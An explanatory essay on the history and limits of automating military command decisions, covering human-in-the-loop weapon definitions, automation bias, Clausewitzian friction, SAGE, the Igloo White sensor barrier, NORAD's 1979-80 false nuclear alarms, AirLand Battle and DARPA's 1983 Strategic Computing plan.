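# Automating Battlefield Decisions and the Limits of Computing in War

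## What it means to automate decisions in battle

Command and control is the military term for the people, procedures and equipment a commander relies on to learn what is happening, make decisions and direct forces. Battle management is the part of this work done during a fight: tracking friendly and enemy forces, assigning weapons or units to tasks, and adjusting the plan. Since the 1950s, armed forces have tried to automate parts of both with computers. They started with air defence, where aircraft and missiles leave little time for discussion, and moved on to programs for assessing a battlefield, predicting an enemy's next move and proposing a response.

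*Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's human-factors design standard, defines automation as a device or system independently accomplishing a function that a human used to carry out. The definition applies to single functions. A decision in battle consists of several, so an armed force can automate some of them and leave the rest to people.

### The steps of one decision

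Suppose a warship's radar detects an aircraft 40 kilometres away, flying towards the ship at 250 metres a second. The aircraft will be overhead in 160 seconds, and the crew must decide before then whether to fire on it.

The radar first sends out pulses and uses the echoes to measure the aircraft's distance and bearing, and a computer joins successive echoes into a track with a speed and a course. Identifying the aircraft is harder. The ship transmits a coded query, which friendly military aircraft carry a transponder to answer. A correct answer is strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but silence is weak evidence that it is hostile, because a civilian aircraft or a friendly one with faulty equipment may also fail to answer. The crew therefore looks for other clues, such as whether the aircraft keeps to an airline route, replies to a radio warning or begins to descend, and software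 can combine these clues into a score.

The crew also has to predict where the aircraft will go and what its pilot intends to do. The aircraft's speed and course determine where it will be in thirty seconds, within the limits of how sharply it can turn. Radar measurements cannot establish the pilot's intent.

Then someone must weigh one possible mistake against the other. Let *p* be the probability that the aircraft is attacking, *A* the harm that follows if the ship holds fire against an attacker, and *W* the harm of shooting down an aircraft that intended none. Assume for simplicity that firing always stops an attack. Holding fire then costs *pA* on average and firing costs (1 − *p*)*W*, so firing does less harm when

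*p* > *W* / (*A* + *W*).

A captain who counts a wrongful shooting as four times as bad as a hit on the ship should fire only if the chance of an attack is above 80 per cent. One who counts the two as equally bad should fire if it is above 50 per cent. A computer can do this arithmetic at once, and it may be able to estimate *p*, the chance of an attack. But no sensor supplies *A* and *W*, the harm from a hit and from a wrongful shooting, so a person has to say what the lives on each side are worth. Recent writers on machine learning describe this as a division of labour between prediction and judgement. Engineers who write a firing threshold into the software make that valuation in advance for every aircraft the ship meets.

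The remaining steps are to choose an action and carry it out. The ship might fire, warn the aircraft again, turn away, or wait ten seconds for a better look. A conventional program picks only among the options its designers listed. Machines have launched and steered missiles for decades.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) grouped the steps in such a chain into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Designers can automate each function to a different degree. They also warned that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it, and can create new coordination work. The sailor who once plotted the aircraft by hand, for example, now watches a screen and has to notice when the plot is wrong.

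### Approving, vetoing and setting the rules

With a person "in the loop", the system may track, identify and recommend targets, but it fires only after an operator approves the target. With a person "on the loop", the system selects targets and fires unless an operator stops it. A force can also limit its role to setting the rules beforehand (the area, the hours and the kinds of target) and leave the system to apply them.

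The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) classifies weapons by the operator's role. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further intervention. An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon that lets operators end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs.

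Under the directive, a weapon counts as semi-autonomous as long as a human operator selects the targets. Software may still find, track and identify potential targets, cue the operator to them, rank the ones selected and time the shot. On the warship, a computer could carry out almost all the steps above and leave the captain only a button to press.

An operator's approval can also become outdated. The operator may select a specific group, such as a particular formation of tanks, instead of a single vehicle. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 Just Security article, gives the example of a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a tank formation scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. The tanks scatter before the drones arrive. The Pentagon's definitions don't make clear whether the operator's approval still covers a lone tank somewhere in the area.

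The same drone can be autonomous or semi-autonomous, depending on the orders of the force that flies it. According to the same article, the US company Anduril marketed its Altius drone as a weapon with an operator on the loop, capable of running a whole mission by itself. Its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision on each target.

The value of an operator's veto depends on how much time and attention the operator can give each decision. The Department of Defense generally requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. It exempts from this review operator-supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed vessels against time-critical or saturation attacks, provided that they target equipment and not people. The reason is that a crew that deliberates over each of twenty incoming missiles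 will be hit, but such attacks also leave the operator the least time to object.

Operators can fail to pay attention even when they have plenty of time. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or its silence, instead of checking for oneself. *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) defines it more narrowly, as deference to automated recommendations even when they are demonstrably wrong. The broader definition also covers an operator who hears no alarm and stops looking. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat also fear that officers who habitually defer to software would gradually become worse at catching its mistakes, because commanders learn to make sense of confused situations through repeated practice, and these officers would get less of it.

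These problems extend well beyond weapons. A decision support system is software that informs or recommends a decision which a person formally takes. According to an essay in E-International Relations (2022), anything built into the process that produces such a decision shapes the result before anyone formally decides. US Army planners, for instance, mark "decision points" in advance, when they expect the commander to make a key choice, and list prepared courses of action in a matrix beside the events that would call for each. During the operation, somebody has to judge whether those events have occurred. If software makes that judgment, it strongly influences which plan the commander adopts, even though the commander gives the order. The directive applies only to weapon systems, and according to Just Security, it is unclear where software agents that plan and carry out multi-step actions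 would fall.

The Pentagon's directive on weapons requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase has no agreed definition, and US diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level varies with the weapon and the circumstances. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days. A week later Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to the secretary of defense that he was concerned a hurried revision might compress testing and curtail human judgement. In the same month, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Senate Armed Services Committee endorsed a draft law that would require "appropriate levels of human judgment".

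### Friction, fog and unknown odds

The warship example involves one aircraft, a working radar and a short list of options. War is seldom that simple, and the classic account of why is *On War*, by Carl von Clausewitz, a Prussian general of the Napoleonic wars. He used the word friction for the many small mishaps that separate real war from war on paper. He compared it to the experience of a traveller who expects to finish two easy stages before night, then finds that there are no fresh horses, the roads are bad and it is dark, and is glad to arrive at all. An army is more vulnerable than the traveller because it consists of individuals, any of whom can cause a delay. Rain can turn a three-hour march into eight hours. Mist can hide the enemy or keep a report from reaching the general. Danger and physical exertion make all of this worse, and Clausewitz thought they might be the greatest causes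 of friction.

Later writers use "fog" to mean the unreliability of what a commander knows. Clausewitz wrote, in the modern translation quoted in *Living With Fog and Friction* (Pietrucha, 2016), that three quarters of the factors behind action in war lie in a fog of greater or lesser uncertainty. He held that most reports are false and that fear multiplies the falsehoods. An inexperienced officer is worst off when the reports agree, because each false report seems to confirm the last. The historian Eugenia Kiesling (2001) argues that Clausewitz counted bad information as a form of friction, along with fear and hardship, and she rejects the common view that friction is physical and fog is mental. This matters for automation because, if she is right, better sensors would reduce only one source of friction.

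In addition to mishaps and bad reports, Clausewitz described the difficulty of fighting an enemy who reacts. He wrote that a theory can deal only with classes of events, never with the individual case, and an intelligent opponent deliberately creates cases that don't fit the classes. Computer programs have the same limitation. If a ship's software treats every silent, descending aircraft as hostile, an enemy who learns the rule will attack in level flight.

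He thought the difficulty varied, however. Junior ranks deal with fewer ends and means, and with facts they can mostly see, while at the top almost everything depends on the commander's talent. Rules also work better when the outcome depends on physical forces than when it depends on what people will do next, so a theory of tactics is easier to develop than a theory of strategy. If he was right, automation should do best at intercepting a missile, worse at directing a division, and worst at deciding what purpose a victory should serve.

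Decision theorists use the words risk and uncertainty to describe much the same slope. A decision involves risk when the odds are known, as with dice, or with a transponder whose failure rate technicians have measured over thousands of hours. It involves uncertainty when nobody knows the odds, or when nobody can even list what might happen. The firing rule above needs a value for *p*. In the first week of a crisis, there are no earlier attacks from which to calculate one, and the calculation leaves out any ruse that no one has thought of. Software can still display a figure such as 83 per cent, but that figure rests on its designers' assumptions, or on data from some other time and place, and nothing on the screen distinguishes it from a measured rate.

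### Correct programs that do the wrong thing

A specification states what a program is supposed to do. Engineers verify a program by checking that it meets its specification, and validate it by checking that the specification fits the world in which the program will run. If the specification is to label as hostile every aircraft that fails to answer the identification query, a program that meets it will label an airliner with a broken transponder as hostile.

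The fault in that example is in the sentence the program carries out, not in the programming, so no amount of verification would find it. The computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith argued in the 1980s that every program rests on such a partial model of the world, and that proofs of correctness can show only that a program is correct relative to its model.

The Department of Defense requires "rigorous" verification and validation for weapons with autonomous functions, though its directive defines neither term. It also requires realistic trials that give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as anticipated against adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures. But trials include only the countermeasures that the testers thought of. The directive partly allows for this by listing "unanticipated situations on the battlefield" among the causes of failure, calling for monitoring after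 a weapon enters service, and requiring proof before fielding that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. These sensible provisions imply that some faults will appear only in use.

Clausewitz had a similar view of training soldiers. He wrote that peacetime exercises were a weak substitute for war but far better than mechanical drill, because a soldier who has met a difficulty even once is half acquainted with it. The benefit depends on the soldier's ability to apply lessons from an exercise to a different battle. Testers would have to establish how far a given program can do the same.

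### Two claims and a reply

Critics of automated command have made two claims that need different evidence. The first is that war cannot be modelled well enough to automate judgement in it, because friction, deception and the enemy's reactions will always produce events that neither the designers' rules nor the data covered. The second is that such systems cannot be tested well enough to be trusted, because the only full test is a war. The second claim could be true even if the first were false. A system might perform well in battle even though nobody, including a government deciding whether to buy it, could have known beforehand that it would.

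Defenders of automation reply that both claims hold machines to a standard no crew has ever met. People in combat are slow, tired, frightened and often wrong. The fair comparison, they argue, is between the machine's mistakes and those people would have made with the same aircraft on the same radar. Clausewitz, whom critics often quote, supports this argument, since much of the friction he describes comes from exhausted and frightened people. A computer does not tire in the twentieth hour of a watch, and even a modest program, far short of a full model of war, could do better than a crew in that state.

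The argument that a machine errs less often than a tired crew is strong for narrow and rapid tasks, but error rates are only part of the comparison. Different crews tend to make different mistakes, whereas every copy of a program makes the same one, and an enemy who finds it can use it against the whole fleet. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat similarly worry that commanders who all rely on similar AI systems could miss the same surprises. The proper comparison is also usually between a crew with good instruments and a crew whose instruments also recommend an answer, rather than between a machine and an unaided person. Automation bias can make the crew that receives recommendations perform worse. The biggest problem for the argument's defenders is that it is a claim about performance in war, so someone has to measure both machine and crew under conditions close enough to war for the result to count.

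## Computers in command before 1980: air defence, the Vietnam sensor barrier and false nuclear alarms

Air defence was the first part of battle that an armed force handed to computers on a large scale. In the 1950s the US Air Force feared a nuclear raid by Soviet bombers, and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory developed SAGE (the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment) to track and intercept them. The network linked 23 sites across the United States and Canada, according to the Computer History Museum's *A SAGE Defense*. Before SAGE, operators read positions off radar screens and telephoned them to a room where others plotted them by hand, which was too slow for jets arriving in large numbers.

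### How SAGE worked

Equipment at the radar stations converted analogue echoes into digital reports of each aircraft's distance and bearing, then sent them over telephone lines to a direction centre. A computer there put the reports from many radars on a single map and turned them into tracks. It obtained altitudes by querying separate height-finding radars. *Recollections of the SAGE System*, by the retired Air Force captain Casteel, describes an active computer and a standby one, so that the defence could continue if the active one broke down.

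The computer then calculated where a fighter could meet a bomber. Suppose a bomber is 240 kilometres due north of a fighter base and flying east at 15 kilometres a minute, and the fighter can fly at 25. After *t* minutes the bomber is still 240 kilometres north of the base and is now 15*t* kilometres east of it, while the fighter has covered 25*t* kilometres. They can meet when

240² + (15*t*)² = (25*t*)²,

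which gives *t* = 12. The fighter should fly straight to a point 240 kilometres north and 180 kilometres east of its base. If the bomber turns after three minutes, that answer is wrong, but the next radar reports reveal the turn and the computer solves the equation again. A person with a pencil could do this for one bomber. A mass raid would require it for dozens at once, over and over.

SAGE's operators still decided what an aircraft was and whether to attack it. They sat at consoles and used a light gun, a pointing device held against the screen, to request information about a blip or assign it an identification number. In Parasuraman and colleagues' scheme, SAGE automated the gathering of information and much of its analysis, but left the choice of action to people.

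Nobody ever found out how well SAGE would have worked in a war. In 1954 engineers ran an experimental forerunner on Cape Cod, mainly to collect statistics on capacity and accuracy. Such trials could show how many aircraft a centre could follow and how precisely, but not how many bombers would get through if Soviet crews jammed the radars, flew in low, or arrived after missiles had destroyed the direction centres. By the time SAGE was fully operational in 1963, the main threat had shifted from the bombers it was built to track to missiles. *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* (Finn and DuPont, 2020) recounts that Severo Ornstein, who worked on SAGE, later co-founded Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility.

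### Igloo White

The next major experiment after air defence took place in the jungles of Vietnam and Laos. By 1966 Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary, had concluded that bombing North Vietnam was not stopping the flow of men and supplies to the South. According to the Air & Space Forces Association's *Igloo White* (2004), a Harvard law professor suggested a barrier of mines, wire and strongpoints across Vietnam and Laos, and McNamara asked a group of university scientists, the Jasons, to study the idea. They reported in August that an air-supported barrier of mines and sensors, built mostly from existing parts, might be in place about a year after approval.

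The Joint Chiefs of Staff had objected that a barrier would need six or seven divisions and up to four years. McNamara sent them the Jasons' study but appointed a general to build the system before they replied. The existing technology was inadequate, and the Marines, who disagreed with the concept, made poor progress on the section in Vietnam. Its sensors went to the besieged outpost at Khe Sanh in January 1968, where even the Marines found them very effective for tracking the enemy. The Pentagon cancelled the Vietnamese section in 1969, but the section in Laos survived under the name Igloo White.

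The sensor barrier targeted the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the network of roads through Laos that supplied North Vietnamese forces in the South. Aircraft dropped about 20,000 battery-powered sensors along it. Acoustic sensors, which hung in trees or stuck in the ground, picked up engines and voices, while seismic sensors detected vibrations. Because the fall destroyed some sensors, crews dropped them in strings of five or six so that at least three would work. The batteries lasted a few weeks, and then aircraft had to drop replacements.

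The sensors' signals were too weak to reach the computer centre at Nakhon Phanom in Thailand, so aircraft circled day and night to relay them. The first relay planes carried 17 or 18 people on flights of about ten hours. At the centre, two of the most powerful IBM computers then available compared the signals with stored maps of the trail and the position of each sensor.

The hardest part was distinguishing trucks from wind, thunder, rain and animals, especially frogs. A string of sensors made this easier, because a truck trips them in order. A truck that passes two sensors 500 metres apart in 90 seconds is travelling at 20 kilometres an hour. If it stays on the road and doesn't stop, it should be about 1.7 kilometres farther on in five minutes. Analysts used such predictions to direct strike aircraft, which could sometimes arrive within that time. The sensors were "listening—not viewing—devices",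 as an Air Force general explained in 1971, so pilots usually could not aim at a particular truck and bombed a whole zone instead.

McNamara had estimated in 1966 that the entire barrier, including the part in Vietnam, would cost about $1 billion. An official study, *IGLOO WHITE (Initial Phase)*, describes the programme as "exceedingly costly and complex". Its results are harder to establish. The Air Force reported 6,000 trucks destroyed or damaged on the trail in the dry season of 1968–69, 10,000 in 1969–70 and 20,000 in 1970–71. The published figures don't separate trucks found by sensors from those found by aircrews, and the crews of the AC-130 gunships, the most effective aircraft against trucks, mostly found their own targets.

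Many officials in Washington did not believe the totals. Senate staff wrote in 1971 that the latest figure greatly exceeded the number of trucks the US embassy thought existed in all of North Vietnam, and that officials generally cut the totals by about 30 per cent. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency discounted pilots' claims by 75 per cent, a figure the Air & Space Forces Association calls arbitrary. These discounts would reduce the 20,000 trucks claimed for 1970–71 to 14,000 or 5,000. The Air Force historian Eduard Mark later found that the claims roughly matched the number of trucks North Vietnam imported. He thought this made them a reasonable basis for discussion but did not prove them.

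Commanders could not tell how well the system worked by watching it operate. Crews bombing a zone at night could not count wrecks, and if a sensor fell silent afterwards, the truck might be burning, its driver might have switched off the engine, or a bomb might have hit the sensor.

The North Vietnamese adapted too. They destroyed sensors, drove animals up the trail to trigger false reports, and hung buckets of urine in the trees to fool chemical detectors that responded to human sweat and urine. They also built one or two miles of new road a day, and some routes had no sensors. In 1972 their tanks appeared in South Vietnam after travelling the length of the trail undetected. The sensors found tens of thousands of trucks, which was a real achievement. But the system's designers wanted to stop an army's supplies, and even the Air Force's own totals could not show that they had succeeded.

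### Westmoreland's forecast and van Creveld's answer

William Westmoreland, who commanded US forces in Vietnam when McNamara proposed the barrier, was sceptical of it. He called it "a noble idea" but "highly theoretical", and wrote in his memoirs that no fence, electronic or otherwise, would work without men to cover it by fire. Yet in October 1969, when he was the Army's chief of staff, he told the Association of the United States Army that an automated battlefield was at most about ten years away. He predicted that sensors would watch the combat area around the clock, computers would help to locate and track the enemy almost instantly, and automated fire control would make hits almost certain. The Army would need far fewer soldiers to pin down an enemy.

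Westmoreland's forecast had some basis. Khe Sanh had shown that sensors could help defenders find attackers around a fixed position, where every approach mattered and the guns were already in range. He extended this to battlefields in general, where it would work only if the enemy kept moving through the watched area and kept producing signals that sensors could recognise. On the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the North Vietnamese were learning to avoid both. American officers revived much the same hope in the 1990s, when they had better sensors.

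The military historian Martin van Creveld offered a more general reason for doubt in *Command in War* (1985). He describes the history of command as an endless search for certainty about the enemy, the surroundings and one's own forces. How certain a commander can be depends on how much information he has and how much the task requires. An army short of information can therefore either gather and process more, or reorganise itself and its task so that it needs less.

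Armies with computers and radios tend to seek more information, and van Creveld argues that this creates a need for still more. A headquarters that wants more information needs more staff, specialists and communications, and coordinating them requires further reports. Officers in the field spend time answering questions, the staff spends time sorting the answers, and decisions wait until the picture is complete, by which time the enemy has often moved.

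Vietnam was Van Creveld's main modern example. Helicopters let battalion, brigade and even division commanders hover over a single company in a firefight, and each would call the captain on the ground for information while he was trying to direct his men. Headquarters in Saigon and officials in Washington relied on statistics to follow a war with no front line. Many of the figures measured what was easy to count instead of what mattered, and the demand for them kept growing. Van Creveld called the result an information pathology.

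His alternative was to divide a task among units that can each handle their part with little guidance, and to let junior commanders make as many decisions as possible. The senior commander still needs regular reports, and should send trusted officers to find out whatever he most needs to know. At Jena in 1806, Napoleon did not know that the main Prussian army was fighting one of his marshals at Auerstedt. The French won both battles because the marshal's corps could fight alone.

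The argument explains why a faster computer may not produce faster command, but it has limits. Delegation works only if junior officers are well trained and share an understanding of the aim. The United States might also have lost in Vietnam with a leaner command system, because the command system did not cause its political problems. A national government will not let a local commander decide whether to start a nuclear war, and its leaders will want as much certainty as they can get in the few minutes they have to decide.

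### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

The North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), run jointly by the United States and Canada, was responsible for warning of a missile attack. Satellites detected the heat of missile engines, and radars detected the missiles themselves. Computers in NORAD's command post under Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado processed the data and sent results to the Pentagon, its alternate command post, and the Strategic Air Command, which controlled US nuclear bombers and land-based missiles. Soviet land-based missiles would have taken about half an hour to arrive, and submarine-launched missiles less time.

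False indications were routine. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) counted 147 conferences held between January 1979 and June 1980 to assess detections that might have indicated a threat to North America. Officers called a higher-level threat conference only four times in 1979 and 1980, and they never called the conference that would have brought in the president.

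On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass attack. According to a later summary by the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, they displayed 1,400 ballistic missiles. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president. In a memorandum forwarded within the White House with *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979), Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained that a test scenario had reached the live warning display. Within a minute, officers at the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command noticed that the display was inconsistent with the satellites and radars, which were working normally and had detected no attack. They concluded in under six minutes that the alarm was false.

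Newspapers reported that somebody had caused the false alarm by loading the wrong tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion, because test software had entered the live display in a way nobody could explain. After a four-month investigation, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote that his staff could not reproduce the failure and that a person, a computer or both might have caused it. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate test computer but had not received the money. After the alarm it got a $16 million test facility outside the mountain. Accounts also differ on how far the warning spread. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) write in *False alarm, nuclear danger* that missile crews received it and strapped themselves into their chairs, but Brown told the president that no US nuclear forces had been ordered to raise their alert.

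A faulty 46-cent chip caused the June 1980 alarms. To check its lines, NORAD continuously sent the other command posts a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos. At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, Strategic Air Command's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, and soon afterwards 200. The command ordered bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. NORAD's own screens showed no missiles because they received their data by another route.

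Officers at the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. Hart and Goldwater give their reasons: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no plausible pattern, and different posts were seeing different attacks. Even so, the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat. NORAD changed its software to catch any repetition, but this did not prevent a second alarm three days later, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980).

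A memoir by Robert Gates, a former White House official, illustrates how little time there was. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, took a call at three in the morning reporting 250 Soviet missiles, and then another reporting 2,200. He was a minute from telephoning the president when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed no attack. The Archive's 2012 account dates this to November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. The time of the first call better matches the June alarm.

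The role of human judgement reassured officials. Brown praised a design that let it override computer mistakes, and the senators wrote that the human part of the system had corrected the electronic part. That is true, but the officers also had independent data to judge by. Some sensors fed the command posts directly, without passing through NORAD's computers, so a fault in those computers could not corrupt every display. Leveson (2019), in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, credits very conservative engineering with keeping past false alarms from leading to any loss.

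A rough calculation with invented figures shows how much the direct feeds mattered. Suppose a false warning appears once every 200 days, a real attack always triggers a warning, and the chance of attack on an ordinary day is one in 100,000. Then about one warning in 500 is real. If a severe crisis raised the chance of attack to one in 1,000 a day, one warning in six would be real. But if the satellites would miss a real mass attack only once in 100 times, and they detect nothing, the chance that the crisis warning is real falls back to about one in 500. Nobody can measure the daily chance of a nuclear attack, but the calculation illustrates an argument by the political scientist Scott Sagan, summarised by the National Security Archive, that the same false alarm could have been far more dangerous during a political crisis or if it had coincided with a Soviet missile test.

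Sagan also criticised officials for blaming a cheap chip or a wrong tape instead of the organisation. Official audits partly support him. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, blamed the failures on faulty procedures and too few software checks on outgoing warnings. The Joint Chiefs and the Air Force had made NORAD use standard military computers that were unsuited to its work, and the Air Force had accepted the deficient system in September 1979, two months before the first of these alarms. Chip failures are common, but this one put bomber crews on alert because the message used to test the line was an attack warning with zeros in it, and nothing verified the message before it went out. NORAD later changed the message format and added checks on outgoing warnings.

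The people in the system had weaknesses as well. The senators noticed confusion after the crews had recognised the error, and asked whether the crews could have handled a real attack that followed a burst of bad data. Brown worried that repeated false alarms would lead people to ignore a real one. This danger differs from automation bias, and reducing one can worsen the other, because officers who learn to distrust the display are less likely to be misled by a faulty chip but slower to respond to a real missile.

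Some of the pressure on both people and computers came from the war plan. In 1979 Odom, a military aide in the White House, argued against a new option to launch land-based missiles during an attack, because the warning systems were "just not good enough", in words quoted by the National Security Archive. Van Creveld's second choice, changing the task so that it needs less information, applies here. Commanders can start bomber engines on weak evidence and shut them down minutes later, but they cannot reverse a missile launch. A country whose forces can survive a first strike does not have to decide whether to launch based on a warning display.

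## AirLand Battle and DARPA's plan for machine battle management, 1982–1986

NORAD's officers had minutes to decide whether an attack was real. Commanders in a land war in Europe would have had hours or days, but they would have had to follow thousands of vehicles, work out where each formation was going and organise a response by units spread over a huge area. In 1982 the US Army adopted AirLand Battle, a doctrine that made these tasks harder. A year later DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, proposed building computers that could take over some of them.

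### The second echelon

The Soviet Union and its allies in the Warsaw Pact had more tanks, guns and soldiers in central Europe than NATO did, and they planned to use them in echelons. The US Air Force's *Soviet Army Echelonment* describes classical echelonment as a series of waves. Skinner (1988), in *Airland Battle Doctrine*, wrote that a Soviet commander would typically put between a third and a half of his force in the second echelon, and that units from armies down to battalions used the same arrangement. A Soviet second echelon already had its mission when the battle began, unlike an American reserve, which waited until its commander found a use for it.

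The US Army's 1976 manual had concentrated on the first wave. It called for as much firepower as possible at the front, no tactical reserves, and sideways shifts of troops towards any breakthrough. A defender who beat the first wave by moving everything into its path would have little left when the next one arrived. General Donn Starry, who in 1977 took charge of the command that writes Army doctrine, considered the neglect of the second wave a major fault. The Dupuy Institute's *Extending the Battlefield* (2017) summarises his March 1981 article on the subject. Starry argued that deep strikes were absolutely necessary to win and had to be closely coordinated, over time, with the fighting at the front. He also presented the idea as a way to unify the many new systems then entering service.

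### Four principles and a timetable

The new doctrine appeared in the US Army's *Operations* (1982), a field manual written mainly by Lieutenant Colonel Huba Wass de Czege. It rests on four principles. Initiative means setting the terms of the battle through action, and junior officers were to depart from the plan without hesitation when they saw an opportunity. Depth means using all available distance, time and resources, including the ground far behind the enemy's front. Agility means acting faster than the enemy, so that each blow lands before they have answered the last. Synchronisation means fitting every unit's actions into one effort, so that none is wasted. According to the US Army's *AirLand battle emerges*, soldiers would mainly handle the fight at the front, while the Air Force, helped by army helicopters and long-range artillery, wore down the enemy's second echelon.

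The 1982 manual measures the battlefield in hours. Commanders fight the enemy within an "area of influence" and watch a larger "area of interest" for forces that may matter later. The limits depend on how long the enemy would need to reach the front:

| Level of command | Area of influence | Area of interest |
|---|---|---|
| Battalion | up to 3 hours | up to 12 hours |
| Brigade | up to 12 hours | up to 24 hours |
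| Division | up to 24 hours | up to 72 hours |
| Corps | up to 72 hours | up to 96 hours |
| Above corps | up to 96 hours | beyond 96 hours |

A corps, which commands several divisions, therefore had to fight formations that might not reach the front for three days. Its own operations generally took three or four days, so a second echelon could arrive during one. Divisions and corps had reconnaissance units that could supply much of the information they needed out to 150 kilometres beyond the front. For information from farther away, they depended on higher headquarters.

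At these distances, delay makes a moving target harder to find. Suppose an enemy column is moving along a road at 8 to 12 kilometres an hour (the figures are invented). If headquarters needs eight hours to pass on the sighting, make a decision and get aircraft over the road, the column will be 64 to 96 kilometres farther on, and the pilots will have to search 32 kilometres of road. If headquarters needs only two hours, the pilots will have to search 8 kilometres. Every junction adds another road to search. Headquarters can reduce the search by reacting faster, by predicting the column's movement better, or by choosing a fixed target, such as a bridge the column has to cross.

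The manual called for a corps with limited numbers of aircraft and long-range guns to delay, disrupt or divert selected forces in the second echelon, not to destroy the echelon. It required each attack to serve a specific goal. If a corps needs 18 hours to defeat the first echelon and the second is 12 hours away, deep attacks have to gain at least six hours. Delaying the wrong division would not gain that time. To choose the right one, the staff has to estimate the enemy's order of march, the progress of the battle at the front and the availability of aircraft, and revise the plan whenever one of these changes.

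Intelligence officers predicted the enemy's moves with what the US Army called templates. They began with a diagram of how Soviet units usually deployed for a given kind of operation and fitted it to the actual terrain and weather. Then they listed the events they expected between seven days and one hour before an attack, such as fuel and ammunition moving up, and compared incoming reports with the list. The manual calls the diagrams of usual deployments "rough tools" and cautions that they are open to significant error and to deception.

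This method works best against an enemy who keeps to a pattern. Skinner gives reasons to expect this of Soviet divisions, which had detailed plans, little freedom to revise them, and a command system that punished risk. He adds that Soviet doctrine called for bold exploitation of changing circumstances, and that Soviet leaders knew their system did not encourage it. But AirLand Battle was meant to wreck the enemy's plan. A division that had lost its bridges and its orders would stop behaving like the template, so a successful deep attack would make the next prediction less reliable.

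### Initiative below and synchronisation above

Some soldiers objected that synchronisation from above conflicts with initiative below. Suppose a battalion commander finds an undefended bridge ten hours before he is scheduled to cross the river. If he uses his initiative, he will cross at once. But his own side's artillery and aircraft may be due to hit the far bank that afternoon, and his fuel may be on its way to another unit. Fuel supply was a large problem in itself, since Skinner quotes an estimate that one armoured division would burn 450,000 gallons a day. The commander may lose the bridge if he waits for a new schedule, but if he goes ahead, every unit that was supposed to support him has to change its plans, and any that don't hear he has crossed may fire on him.

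The US Army's answer was the mission order, which tells subordinates what their commander wants done and why, sets the limits that coordination requires, lists the support available, and leaves the rest to them. If the order no longer fits the situation, a subordinate should propose an alternative. If he can't reach his commander, he should do what he knows his commander would want and report as soon as he can. FM 100-5, the Army's 1982 operations manual, states that "the chaos of battle will not allow absolute control", and tells commanders not to gather more detail than they need, because the extra detail would delay vital information. Van Creveld proposed much the same remedy three years later.

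Officers knew the remedy could easily fail. Hanne, an Army colonel, recounts that in May 1982 General Glenn Otis, then head of the doctrine command, called on the Army to discuss the doctrine and challenge it where appropriate. Skinner saw "a very fine line" between initiative and chaos, because commanders who each seize their own opportunities can end up working against each other. As a safeguard, he described training so extensive that soldiers absorb the wider aim.

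Computers could give more control to either the battalion commander or corps headquarters. Software that rebuilt the schedule of fire and supplies in a few minutes would let the battalion commander keep his bridge. But it would also need a constant flow of reports from him, and it would give corps headquarters the means to direct his every move.

### The radar that lost four aircraft

DARPA's plan *Strategic Computing*, dated 28 October 1983, set out a programme to develop "machine intelligence" and demonstrate it in military applications. It argued that faster, longer-range weapons had sped up battles, filled headquarters with information and made events harder to predict, and that computers with fixed logic were of limited use in such conditions. It illustrated this with an incident from an unnamed recent war.

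Both sides had the same radar, which was supposed to find and track aircraft automatically, follow any manoeuvre and ignore decoys. One side's pilots approached in groups of four and split up in four directions as they came over the horizon. The other side's radar jittered around the centre of the group until it had lost all four. If four aircraft fly apart evenly at 250 metres a second, their average position stays in the middle, and after ten seconds each aircraft is 2.5 kilometres away from it.

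The solution was also simple, but the soldiers at the radar had no way to put it into the machine. Once people in the field had diagnosed the problem, engineers at home recreated the situation, wrote and tested new software, and flew it out. Even as a crash programme, this took several days. DARPA concluded that the armed forces needed computers that were far more adaptive, and that until then commanders would often have to rely solely on people when something unforeseen happened.

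The story is better evidence for giving soldiers software they can modify on the spot than for DARPA's more ambitious conclusion. People noticed the trick and worked out the answer, and most of the delay came from getting the answer into the radar. Modifiable software would have removed much of that delay without any machine intelligence. But the engineers had also used those days to test the change against a reconstruction of the attack. Soldiers who rewrite a rule between raids, or a machine that rewrites its own, would have to skip that test or find a much faster one.

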